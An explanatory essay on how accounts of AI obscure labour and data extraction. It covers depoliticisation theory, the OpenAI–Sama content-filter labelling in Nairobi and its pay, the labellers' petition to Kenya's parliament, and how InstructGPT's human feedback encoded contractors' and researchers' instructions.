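# The depoliticisation of AI: how accounts of the technology hide labour, data extraction and the conditions of production

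## What depoliticisation means and how a generative model is made

Depoliticisation means presenting a matter that involves choices and conflicting interests as technical, natural or settled, so that nobody has to answer for it. The term comes from political science, where scholars mostly used it to describe governments handing decisions to experts and independent bodies. Critics of the AI industry now apply it to the way companies, politicians and journalists talk about artificial intelligence. They argue that describing AI as autonomous, neutral or immaterial hides the people, data and resources behind it, and so prevents arguments about pay, consent and power.

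The criticism is mostly about generative models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of existing material and then produce text, images or sound. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what depoliticisation means and partly on who does what when a company builds such a model.

### A decision moved out of reach

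In 2001 the British political scientist Peter Burnham described depoliticisation as a way of governing by "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". In *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, Wamsley (2024) calls this definition foundational and links the practice to 1970s economic theories that favoured independent, technocratic policymakers over elected ones. The textbook case is the independent central bank. An interest rate rise still hurts borrowers and helps savers, but the finance minister no longer has to defend it.

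In *Depoliticisation*, Flinders and Buller (2006) noted that ministers had championed the practice, and that the World Bank and the United Nations had promoted it to developing countries as a way to build state capacity and market credibility. They also criticised the literature for lacking a clear definition of the term and for not distinguishing between tactics.

Colin Hay, another political scientist, has the model that is easiest to use. He defines politics as "the realm of contingency and deliberation", meaning whatever could be otherwise and whatever people can argue about. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* summarises his model as four levels that issues move between. At the top level, government deals with an issue. At the next, the public argues about it, and below that it is a private matter. The bottom level is necessity, where people treat the issue as something no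 one can change. Depoliticisation is movement down these levels.

If a town is short of money and the councillors cut the evening bus because they would rather mend the roads, the passengers know whom to argue with. Suppose the council instead hires a consultant to rate every route in a spreadsheet, and the notice at the stop says the evening service "is not viable". The passengers lose the bus either way, but the notice doesn't mention whoever chose the number of passengers below which a route stops being viable, or whoever decided that a nurse coming off a late shift counts the same as a man going to the cinema.

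*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* also objects that Hay's ladder describes the movement without explaining it, because he looks for causes in what voters, journalists and politicians believe and pays too little attention to the ideology and power that shape those beliefs. The chapter instead draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that markets look natural only because economists keep describing them that way and the state keeps intervening to support them.

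Nearly all of this work concerned governments. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, published in Policy & Politics, argues that the most significant studies, by Burnham and by Flinders and Buller, concentrate on ministers and neglect actors outside the state, such as the media. An AI company describing its own product is also an actor outside the state, so the concept must be extended to such actors before it can be applied to the AI industry.

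A closer precedent comes from anthropology, in James Ferguson's study of development projects in Lesotho, a small, poor country surrounded by South Africa. *The anti-politics machine* (Ferguson, 1994; first published 1990) argues that such projects turn poverty and powerlessness into "technical" problems for experts to solve. Cochrane's *Constructing “Development” (Ferguson, 1990)* collects the passages that show how. Development agencies' writing on Lesotho did not mention local politics, or that the government was unpopular and unelected. The writers knew this, but a World Bank report was not the place to say it, and colleagues would have dismissed as useless any analysis that did. The agencies explained the country's poverty by its geography instead. Ferguson replied that nobody explains poverty in the South Bronx by its lack of natural resources.

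His argument did not assume a conspiracy. The projects failed by their own standards, the state bureaucracy grew anyway, and each analyst had only written what an agency could use. The pattern showed in the report's statistics, which he wrote were "always wrong in the same way". The same test is useful for accounts of AI. A single press release that omits the workers proves very little, but the omission needs an explanation if twenty press releases leave out the same people.

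### Four framings of AI

Critics object first to talk of AI as an agent acting by itself. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines how prominent people talk this way, based on a close reading of 31 English-language texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT came out. The texts are blog posts, interviews, manifestos, articles and papers by computer scientists, investors, economists and journalists. Thirteen are by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" who expect disaster and five by critics of both camps, and the other three present several views.

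These texts tend to attribute agency first to AI and then to humans, in a more comfortable role. They present AI as a force about to escape its makers, as when the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that any physical confinement could securely hold a superintelligence. Humans then reappear as managers of the danger, as when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress that government and industry together could manage the risks. In this account, nobody has to answer for having built the technology. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues contrast it with an example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli. When a sexist AI system rejects a woman's job application, she is subject to the power of the people who wrote its code and of the people who chose to use it.

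The three researchers chose the 31 texts themselves, for prominence and variety, so the study shows that influential people talk this way, but not how common the habit is or whether it changed the mind of anyone who heard it. One of their own quotations is evidence against their argument, because the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments speaks of *AI labs* in an out-of-control race, and a parliament can summon labs to a hearing. Another part of the argument rests on what models could not do in 2023 and 2024, such as reliable arithmetic, and newer models can do most of those things. The point about responsibility does not depend on those limitations, because some organisation chose to switch the system on, however much it does unaided.

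Rehak (2025) makes this point more bluntly in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, arguing that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the companies and public authorities that program or buy these systems. Rehak also holds that no present system has any agency, since its purposes always come from outside. The argument doesn't require this stronger claim, which is harder to defend now that some software works through long tasks without supervision.

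A second framing presents AI as a neutral tool. Rehak counts neutrality and objectivity among the narratives he disputes, and in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a computing journal, Ben Green lists "objectivity and neutrality" among the frames for examining how the industry talks about ethics. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues see a practical problem. When an office replaces a fallible clerk with a supposedly superior machine, no one is accountable for the machine's mistakes. The word "tool" is a problem only when an account leaves out the people directing it, and Rehak himself proposes calling AI a human-directed tool that society must govern.

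Other accounts present AI as an inevitable force. Critch, in *The UK's National AI Strategy*, argues that the British government described the spread of AI as unavoidable and wholly beneficial while leaving companies to regulate themselves. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that enthusiasts and catastrophists alike treated the future as fixed and left citizens to adapt to it quickly. Hay (2007), in *Why We Hate Politics*, had noticed the same effect in talk about globalisation, which made political intervention look out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also thought that such talk overstated the pace of AI, but progress since has been much faster than they allowed. Even an accurate forecast that a technology will spread can serve as an excuse for avoiding political questions, because it does not settle who should be paid for the technology or how much.

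The last framing makes AI seem immaterial, a thing of code and "cloud". *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, notes that people often present AI systems as "automated or immaterial" when millions of workers keep them running. The word "cloud" similarly obscures the hardware, which is buildings full of computers that belong to someone else.

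These framings do not fit together well, since a neutral tool can hardly be an agent with a will of its own. A company can still use one in its advertising and the other when something goes wrong.

### Who makes a generative model

Production starts with **collecting data**. Developers run software that copies web pages, books, images and recordings in bulk, and they buy or license more. The people who wrote, drew or photographed this material contribute to production whether they know it or not. Paid workers also gather and clean material. GIZ describes them compiling text, audio, images and video from open and proprietary sources and making sure the datasets are complete and usable.

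In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict this material, for instance the next word of a sentence, through repeated attempts and small adjustments. This stage needs an enormous amount of computing but comparatively few people, mainly the developer's own engineers and researchers, who are the people a company usually means by its team.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, and does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers then use **annotation and human feedback** to improve it. Annotation means attaching labels, ratings or corrections to data. Data workers mark the sentiment or intent of a sentence, decide whether a joke is a threat, outline pedestrians for self-driving cars, transcribe speech, write model answers, or say which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses a second model, which predicts how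 people will rate answers, to adjust the first toward the answers they prefer. GIZ calls each annotation a "micro-decision" that builds human judgement into the system.

**Testing** comes next. Evaluators check the model's answers for accuracy, safety and coherence. When its performance drifts or users bring it new kinds of problems, the work goes back to the annotators and the stages repeat, so testing never quite ends.

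Finally, the model has to **run on hardware**. This requires data centres, with their technicians, electricians, cleaners and guards, and the power plants, chip factories and mines that supply them. These workers are also invisible to the user, and most have never been employed by the company whose name appears on the screen.

Data workers rarely have a contract with the developer. Developers commonly hire an outsourcing firm, which employs the workers, or use an annotation platform, a website that distributes tasks to people it classes as independent contractors. GIZ names Sama, CloudFactory and Teleperformance among the outsourcing firms. Annotation platforms include Amazon Mechanical Turk and Remotasks, which belongs to the American company Scale AI. Both firms and platforms may subcontract further. By the time the work reaches a person in Nairobi or Manila, the contract may last a few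 weeks or cover a single batch of tasks, and GIZ found that many workers have no written terms. Subcontracting also leaves many workers without the protection of national labour law, and confidentiality agreements routinely keep them from reporting harm.

So the developer can truthfully say that it does not employ the annotators, and the outsourcing firm that it does not set the budget. The commercial contract between them creates Burnham's "one remove".

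The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri called part of this labour *ghost work* in their 2019 book of that title, and the term caught on. It means human work that customers believe a machine does. Ghost work overlaps with data work, but the two are not the same. Labelling street photographs is data work even if every customer knows that people do it, while secretly typing the replies of a supposedly automatic assistant is ghost work even if no model is trained on them.

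### How many people do this work

Nobody knows how many data workers there are. The large figure in circulation, 154 to 435 million people, comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) and covers online gig workers of every kind, not just data workers. It includes software developers, designers, translators, consultants and clerks, as well as people who do microwork, the small paid tasks that include much of the annotation done on platforms.

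The two ends of the range come from different methods. For the low one, the researchers added up the workers registered on gig platforms. About 60 percent of the platforms had public numbers, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict the rest from web traffic. They then divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms a person signs up to, and got 154 million. Many who register never do any work. Using traffic again, the researchers estimated that about 52 million workers were active, although the conclusion of the same chapter gives 60 million.

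The high estimate comes mainly from a survey run through a firm that puts questionnaires on dead web addresses, so that someone who mistypes a link may land on one. Of the 7,015 people who completed it in 17 low- and middle-income countries, 956 counted as online gig workers, meaning they had done at least one short online task through a website or app in the past twelve months. The researchers weighted the answers, multiplied by the number of internet users in each country, and extended the results to neighbouring countries using their share of traffic to gig platforms. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had an estimated 17.5 million workers and about 81 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's traffic, which gave 21.7 million workers for the region. The total for all regions outside North America was 412.5 million, and older studies supplied the other 22 million or so in the high estimate.

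The range is wide mostly because the low figure counts people registered on platforms, while the high figure counts people who did at least one task in a year. The low figure misses much of China, where traffic data are poor, and the survey method behind the high figure tends to overrepresent men and younger, better-educated people. The researchers checked the survey method against a labour force survey from Vietnam, which they also applied to the Philippines. The two roughly agreed on the number of people whose main work is online gigs, but the World Bank estimate for all gig workers was more than four times the labour force survey's. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, objected to the report's cheerful tone about what the work does for the young and the poor, but did not dispute the count.

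Neither end of the range can serve as a bound on the number of data workers. Most people in the range translate, design or program, while a labeller employed by an outsourcing firm could truthfully answer no to the survey question because no platform handles her pay. Platforms may also miss some workers, since the World Bank's surveys suggest that an average of 1.19 people work behind each account. GIZ puts the number at "millions", which is about as exact as the evidence allows. Platforms have better numbers but rarely release them because they are commercially sensitive.

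### What would show the critics wrong

The critics' claim, in testable form, is that a description of an AI system leaves out people who helped make it or are harmed by it, that leaving them out makes it harder for them to get paid properly, refuse, complain or organise, and that somebody benefits from the omission.

Omission is the easiest part of depoliticisation to show, but it means little on its own. Car advertisements leave out the welders, and this is not considered depoliticisation. An omission matters when readers would expect the text to include the information, as in a report on how a company handled dangerous material, or when the wording implies that no people were involved.

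It is much harder to show that leaving workers out of accounts of AI harms them. GIZ compares data work with the clothing industry, which is awkward for the critics because many garment workers are still badly paid although shoppers have known about sweatshops for decades. If newspapers name the workers and firms but wages stay the same, public ignorance was probably not what kept wages low. A raise or a new contract soon after exposure would be decent evidence that the silence had harmed workers.

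The gain need not be deliberate, as Ferguson's study of Lesotho shows, but it must come from the silence. A company that saves money by hiring in poor countries would still save it if the practice were widely known, unless publicity brought regulators, lawsuits or embarrassed customers.

Five questions apply to any case. What did the company say about its system, and to whom? Whom or what did that account leave out? How did the company leave them out, for example by using a word like "automatic", imposing a confidentiality clause or working through a subcontractor? Who replied when the omission came to light, and what was their defence? Did wages, contracts or law change afterwards, or only the wording?

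## OpenAI's content filter and the labellers in Nairobi, 2021–2022

ChatGPT needed a filter because its predecessor, GPT-3, wrote fluently but sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist sentences. GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words copied from the internet. Perrigo (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for the American magazine TIME, that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much text by hand. OpenAI instead copied a method from social media companies such as Facebook, which already used programs to detect hate speech.

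Such a program learns from passages of text that people have read and labelled as, say, hateful, violent or harmless. It adjusts itself until its labels mostly match theirs, and can then score passages that nobody has read. OpenAI built its detector into ChatGPT to catch abusive answers before users saw them, and used the work to remove such material from training data.

### How the filter learned

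*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes how the company trained a filter for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The paper does not name the firms that supplied the labels. OpenAI has confirmed that workers at Sama, the outsourcing firm it hired in Kenya, contributed to the detector built into ChatGPT, but outsiders can't be certain that the paper describes the same filter.

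Abusive text is rare in ordinary use, so it is hard to collect. Among the prompts OpenAI sampled from its customers, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent hateful threats, so a labeller given random passages would read thousands of harmless ones for each useful one. The researchers therefore used the current version of the filter to score a large random sample of customers' text, with personal details masked. Labellers received some passages chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the filter's prediction was least certain. The researchers trained a new version on the labels and repeated the process.

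In Markov and colleagues' experiment, about 40 percent of the passages chosen this way received at least one label for abuse, compared with 3.4 percent of random ones. They rightly present this as a gain in efficiency, but they do not discuss that someone who reads 100 passages a day would see about 40 abusive ones instead of three or four.

The labels improved the filter substantially. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding rare abuse without flagging harmless text. When they added 60,000 labelled passages from customers' use, the score for hateful content rose from 0.551 to 0.843, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.086 to 0.621.

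### What OpenAI paid and what the labellers took home

Perrigo used hundreds of pages of internal OpenAI and Sama documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had started the story before ChatGPT came out. His contract figures come from the documents, but much of his account of daily conditions relies on the interviews.

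OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work in three teams, each covering one subject. A 2023 Guardian report, quoted in the Jerz's Literacy Weblog post *'It's destroyed me completely'*, puts the number of workers at 51.

The contracts required OpenAI to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the labellers were junior "agents" on a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170, plus about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The senior labellers who checked their work could take home up to $2. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

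The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama was about nine and a half times the lowest take-home wage and a little over six times the highest. Sama said the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, salaries, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. By Sama's figures, OpenAI's rate was still 3.3 to 8.6 times the wage, and the lowest wage was below the minimum wage for a receptionist.

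Sama gave the news site Quartz a rosier account, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), putting monthly pay at $210 to $323, more than double the minimum wage. An agent's $170 and $70 add up to $240, which is within that range, so the two accounts of monthly pay differ little. Sama also said that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. For someone working 180 hours a month, that would be right only if a dollar bought about 25 times as much in Nairobi as in the United States, and the actual difference is far smaller.

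The gap between the rate and the wage also had to cover offices, therapists and managers, so it was not all profit. But the sums were small. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work, for which labellers taking home $1.32 to $2 an hour would have received between $21,000 and $32,000. Doubling their take-home pay for the whole contract would have cost OpenAI about the same amount again, plus tax. In January 2023, ten months after the work stopped, OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $29 billion.

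OpenAI says the work cost about $150,000 in total, which pays for 12,000 hours. Thirty-six people each working 20 nine-hour shifts a month would reach that total in less than two months, but the project lasted about four. Either many of the labellers spent only part of their time on it, or Sama did not bill OpenAI for every hour they worked.

TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI believed it was paying Sama's contractors $12.50 an hour. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, said the real figure was about $1. If OpenAI did believe that, it had mistaken the fee it paid Sama for the workers' wage.

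### Nine hours of reading

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70. Mophat Okinyi, another former labeller, later spoke of up to 700 a day in a Guardian interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

| Passages per shift | Who gives the figure | Time for each | OpenAI's fee for each | Take-home pay for each, at $1.32 an hour |
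|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sama | 7.7 minutes | $1.61 | 17 cents |
| 150 | Employees, low end | 3.6 minutes | 75 cents | 8 cents |
| 250 | Employees, high end | 2.2 minutes | 45 cents | 5 cents |
| 700 | Okinyi, at most | 46 seconds | 16 cents | 2 cents |

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes just over four minutes. Sama's quota leaves time to read and think about it. Someone with 250 passages to label could keep up only if most were short, and Okinyi's 700 would have been possible only if the passages that day were very short.

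Perrigo's statement that OpenAI sent Sama "tens of thousands" of passages allows a rough check on these numbers. Twelve thousand paid hours make about 1,330 shifts, which would cover about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 at 150, the low end of the employees' range. "Tens of thousands" therefore fits Sama's figure better if only one person read each passage. If senior labellers reread much of the work, the low end of the employees' range is also possible.

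All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama offered sessions with counsellors, but the employees said these were unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted more output. Two of them said they could attend only group sessions. Sama called this incorrect and said that staff could see licensed therapists individually at any time.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. Burnham's phrase "at one remove" describes this arrangement, in which OpenAI chose the material and the hourly rate but referred a reporter's questions about the conditions to its supplier.

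### What OpenAI told other researchers

Markov and colleagues published their paper in August 2022, five months after Sama delivered its last labels. They describe in detail how to get good labels. Vague instructions make annotators fall back on their own judgement, so the researchers held regular sessions to go over ambiguous cases. For each category, an auditor rechecked ten passages that annotators had labelled as abusive and ten that the filter had rated as probably abusive. The researchers also trained separate models on two halves of the data and used each to look for mistakes in the other half. If auditors found that more than 30 percent of a sample of the suspect labels were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole batch.

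The sessions left some questions about labelling unresolved. In one document that Perrigo saw, a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which it was unclear whether a character had consented. The document contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Markov and colleagues give the labellers one short paragraph and a note of thanks. According to the paragraph, OpenAI's data vendors chose annotators for their skill and willingness, counsellors vetted them and explained the risks before they agreed, and they could opt out at any point. In the note, Markov and colleagues write that the work "would not have been possible without the contributions of data workers" and hope that better automated systems will leave less of it for people to do. They report how many passages an auditor rechecks but not how many people did the labelling, in which country or for what pay.

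OpenAI disclosed that people had labelled the data but left out the details that would have let anyone check its assurances about their welfare. Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI* reports that workers who later petitioned Kenya's parliament said nobody had adequately warned them about the material and their contracts did not properly describe the job. Markov and colleagues' paragraph on welfare may fairly describe what OpenAI asked its vendors to do, but they wrote it as an account of what happened.

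### How the work ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each, and a billing document listed some as illegal material involving children. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling, eight months before the contracts were due to end, and delivered the last batch in March.

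Four employees said their managers gave the labellers another reason for ending the OpenAI work. The managers blamed Perrigo's report on the people in Nairobi who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, which TIME had published on 14 February. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the firm would be "winding down the OpenAI work". This reason and the earlier one may both be true.

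Sama told the labellers that it did not want to expose them to such content again. They replied that they did the work to provide for their families. Most of them moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up nearly 30 percent of an agent's pay before commission. Others lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation, cutting about 200 jobs on its Facebook contract.

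Publicity does not seem to have helped the labellers. TIME's article about Facebook probably hastened the end of their jobs, and its article about their own work came out ten months after they had stopped, too late to raise their pay on the contract.

### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 four former labellers, including Okinyi and Mathenge, petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. Musau (2023) reported in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* that they wanted an inquiry into Sama and the other companies in Kenya that do such work for foreign technology firms, and into whether the labour ministry had protected them. They said companies had exploited young people by taking unfair advantage of their need for work. They also asked for changes in the law, including protection for outsourced workers in the Employment Act and recognition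 of harmful content as an occupational hazard (Nairobi News, *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*).

The petitioners claimed that they received no psychosocial support while working on ChatGPT. Mathenge, however, told TheWrap that a counsellor did come but seemed unqualified and asked things like "What is your name?" Poor counselling is still a serious complaint, and it is better supported than the claim that there was none.

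In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "challenging work" and said the company set "our own ethical and wellness standards" for annotators. In January, OpenAI had said that Sama was responsible for mental health support. Sama told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI" and could not speak for the company. The word "pilot" fits the image collection, but it fits the text labelling less well, since that work ran for about four months under signed contracts and OpenAI says it was worth three quarters of the agreed sum.

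Parliament seems never to have considered the petition. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions presented between November 2022 and 20 August 2026, and none concerns Sama, OpenAI or data work. The Speaker or a member of parliament presented each one, and the labellers apparently found nobody to present theirs. The Assembly did consider other petitions about technology and work. A petition to ban TikTok reached it five weeks after the labellers filed theirs, and members adopted the committee's report on it in February 2026. Delivery riders who wanted legal recognition waited less than seven months between the presentation of their petition and the adoption of the report on it.

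Members did take up outsourcing by another route. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes a 2024 bill that followed lawsuits by former Sama workers over moderation for Meta, Facebook's owner. In 2025, thirty-five tech workers asked a court to stop the bill. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they argued that the Senate had held no public hearings and had favoured technology companies, and that the president had promised to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

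By July 2026 the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, was telling members that a proposed amendment would "fully recognise remote workers", particularly those in outsourcing, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Gig workers still wanted three clauses of the 2024 bill changed. They told Kipruto of The Standard that the clauses favoured foreign investors over local workers (*How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*).

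## Human feedback: what technical reports say about the people who give it

The labellers in Nairobi helped a program to recognise bad text, whereas developers use human feedback to train a model to write good text. Researchers often describe the aim as fitting the model to "human preferences", a phrase that leaves unclear which humans are meant and who told them what to prefer.

In March 2022, the month Sama delivered its last labels, OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The paper describes how the company built InstructGPT, whose method it later used for ChatGPT.

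### From forty contractors to a score

InstructGPT began as GPT-3. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it continued the text with three more requests for stories.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They first wrote example answers. At the time few customers typed plain instructions into GPT-3, so the contractors also wrote the prompts for about 11,300 of the 12,700 training examples. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

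For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields a comparison of every pair of answers, or six comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine.

Forty people cannot grade every answer a model writes while it is learning, so OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The formula that connects these numbers to the rankings is much older than AI chatbots, and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the chance that a labeller prefers A is

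P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The predicted probability P that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 73 percent when the first answer scores one point higher. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is −ln P for the answer the labeller preferred, averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores a polite letter at 1.5 and a curt one at 0.5. These scores give a probability of 0.73 that the labeller will choose the polite letter. If she does, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If she chooses the curt letter, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores together almost three times as strongly as it would have widened the gap. With scores of 1.2 and 0.8, the loss for choosing the curt letter would be 0.91.

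The formula leaves out the annotator's reasons, so the reward model learns the same thing whether she chose the curt letter because she liked it, because her instructions told her to reward brevity, or because it was late and she had forty more to do.

Finally, OpenAI used the reward model to train the main model. The main model wrote an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from what it had learned from the contractors' examples, because training too hard for high scores can produce text that scores well but that nobody would want. This stage used about 256,000 answers to some 31,000 prompts and required no new human labels.

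Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The final stage of training took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. For these customers, the judgements of 40 people and a little extra training improved the output more than making the model a hundred times larger, so it is hard to call the contractors' contribution marginal.

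### Whose preferences the model learned

OpenAI chose the contractors with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and OpenAI's researchers measured how often these labels matched their own, with a rough cut-off at 75 percent. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. OpenAI asked that last question because, for legal reasons, it could not hire by demographic group.

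The screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Since OpenAI usually paid for only one opinion on each, about a quarter of the recorded preferences might have gone the other way if another contractor had judged them. The screening does not seem to have produced the agreement. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no test and supplied no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 percent, and liked InstructGPT about as much.

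Ouyang and colleagues call these agreement rates "quite high". For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience of the work. They warn against reading much into such figures, because people can agree either because they are right or because they followed the same flawed instructions in the same way.

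In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues say openly whose preferences the phrase "human preferences" refers to. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, doing paid work. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the model also learned the researchers' preferences. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. The researchers do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences.

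While the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor following these instructions could therefore rate a helpful but harmful answer highly for the training data and poorly in the final evaluation, even if her own views had not changed.

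InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was because they had asked their 40 contract labellers to reward modesty about what one can know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to accurately predict the result, then added that the pumpkin would probably not survive.

### Instructions that workers cannot argue with

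Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied data workers who, unlike OpenAI's contractors, mostly had no chat room. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents from three annotation platforms operating in Venezuela and from an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires, which they call by the pseudonym Alamo. They interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people from companies that order such work. They also signed up to the platforms and did the tasks themselves.

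Many of the instructions treated American assumptions as facts. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and "mail truck" meant a United States Postal Service vehicle. One task was to sort faces as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous, categories that made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. Miceli and Posada argue that such categories followed American law on protected groups and were meant to reduce the client's legal risk.

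Commercial purposes shaped the labels as well. Workers rating social media posts had to mark whether each was "building awareness". A post recommending a restaurant's karaoke counted, but one about the author's life did not.

A worker called Gonzalo said that a client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hate speech, but that a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own reading, the client would mark his work as wrong.

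In one set of instructions, the client wrote "We value your individual opinion" and, a few lines later, "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." Quality meant agreement with the client. Managers at Alamo also encouraged staff to consider what the client might want, and most staff said that when in doubt they would go by the client's view, since the client knew what the system was for.

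Miceli and Posada call the whole arrangement the data-production *dispositif*. They take the term from Foucault, who used it for a network of rules, institutions, habits and objects that together make one way of doing things seem natural. Prisons and the police are examples. In data work, the network includes the instructions, the limited choice of buttons on the screen, the accuracy score, the threat of a ban, and the poverty that makes the threat serious. Miceli and Posada claim that these parts together determine what a dataset can record and what it leaves out.

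Miceli and Posada describe a task that asked workers whether images were racist. One image used internet cartoon characters to joke about murdering Jews in an oven. The researchers considered it plainly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count that kind of content as racist. The platform gave workers no way to object, and one who ignored the instruction risked his account and his income. In a dataset built this way, the label appears to show that a person looked at the image and judged it not to be racist.

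Their evidence has limits. They found the platform workers through Facebook and Discord groups and through other workers, so the interviews may lean towards people with similar experiences. Most of the tasks involved classifying images and text for earlier kinds of AI, which leaves less room for judgement than rating a chatbot's answers. Not every client dictated the labels, either. In one Alamo project, workers came up with the Spanish labels for vehicles, although they then spent a lot of time arguing about which words the client would consider neutral Spanish.

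Clients also have a good reason to write instructions. If forty people each apply their own idea of a helpful answer or a hateful post, the model learns from inconsistent labels. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news stories about violence against women in several languages and discussed the labelling together. Even there, the group had to limit how much context it considered and settle on what the researchers call a "tactical consensus". Labelling requires someone to decide the categories, but the workshop annotators took part in that decision, whereas on a platform the client makes it alone. Calling the resulting ratings "human preferences" attributes the client's decisions to the raters.

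### What engineers think annotators do

The title of *Everybody knows what a pothole is* (Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon, 2025) comes from a wrong assumption at an annotation company, that anyone could mark potholes in photographs of roads. Amie managed data there, and one of her jobs used photographs from Japan, where roads and potholes look different from those in Canada. Her annotators could not agree on what they were seeing.

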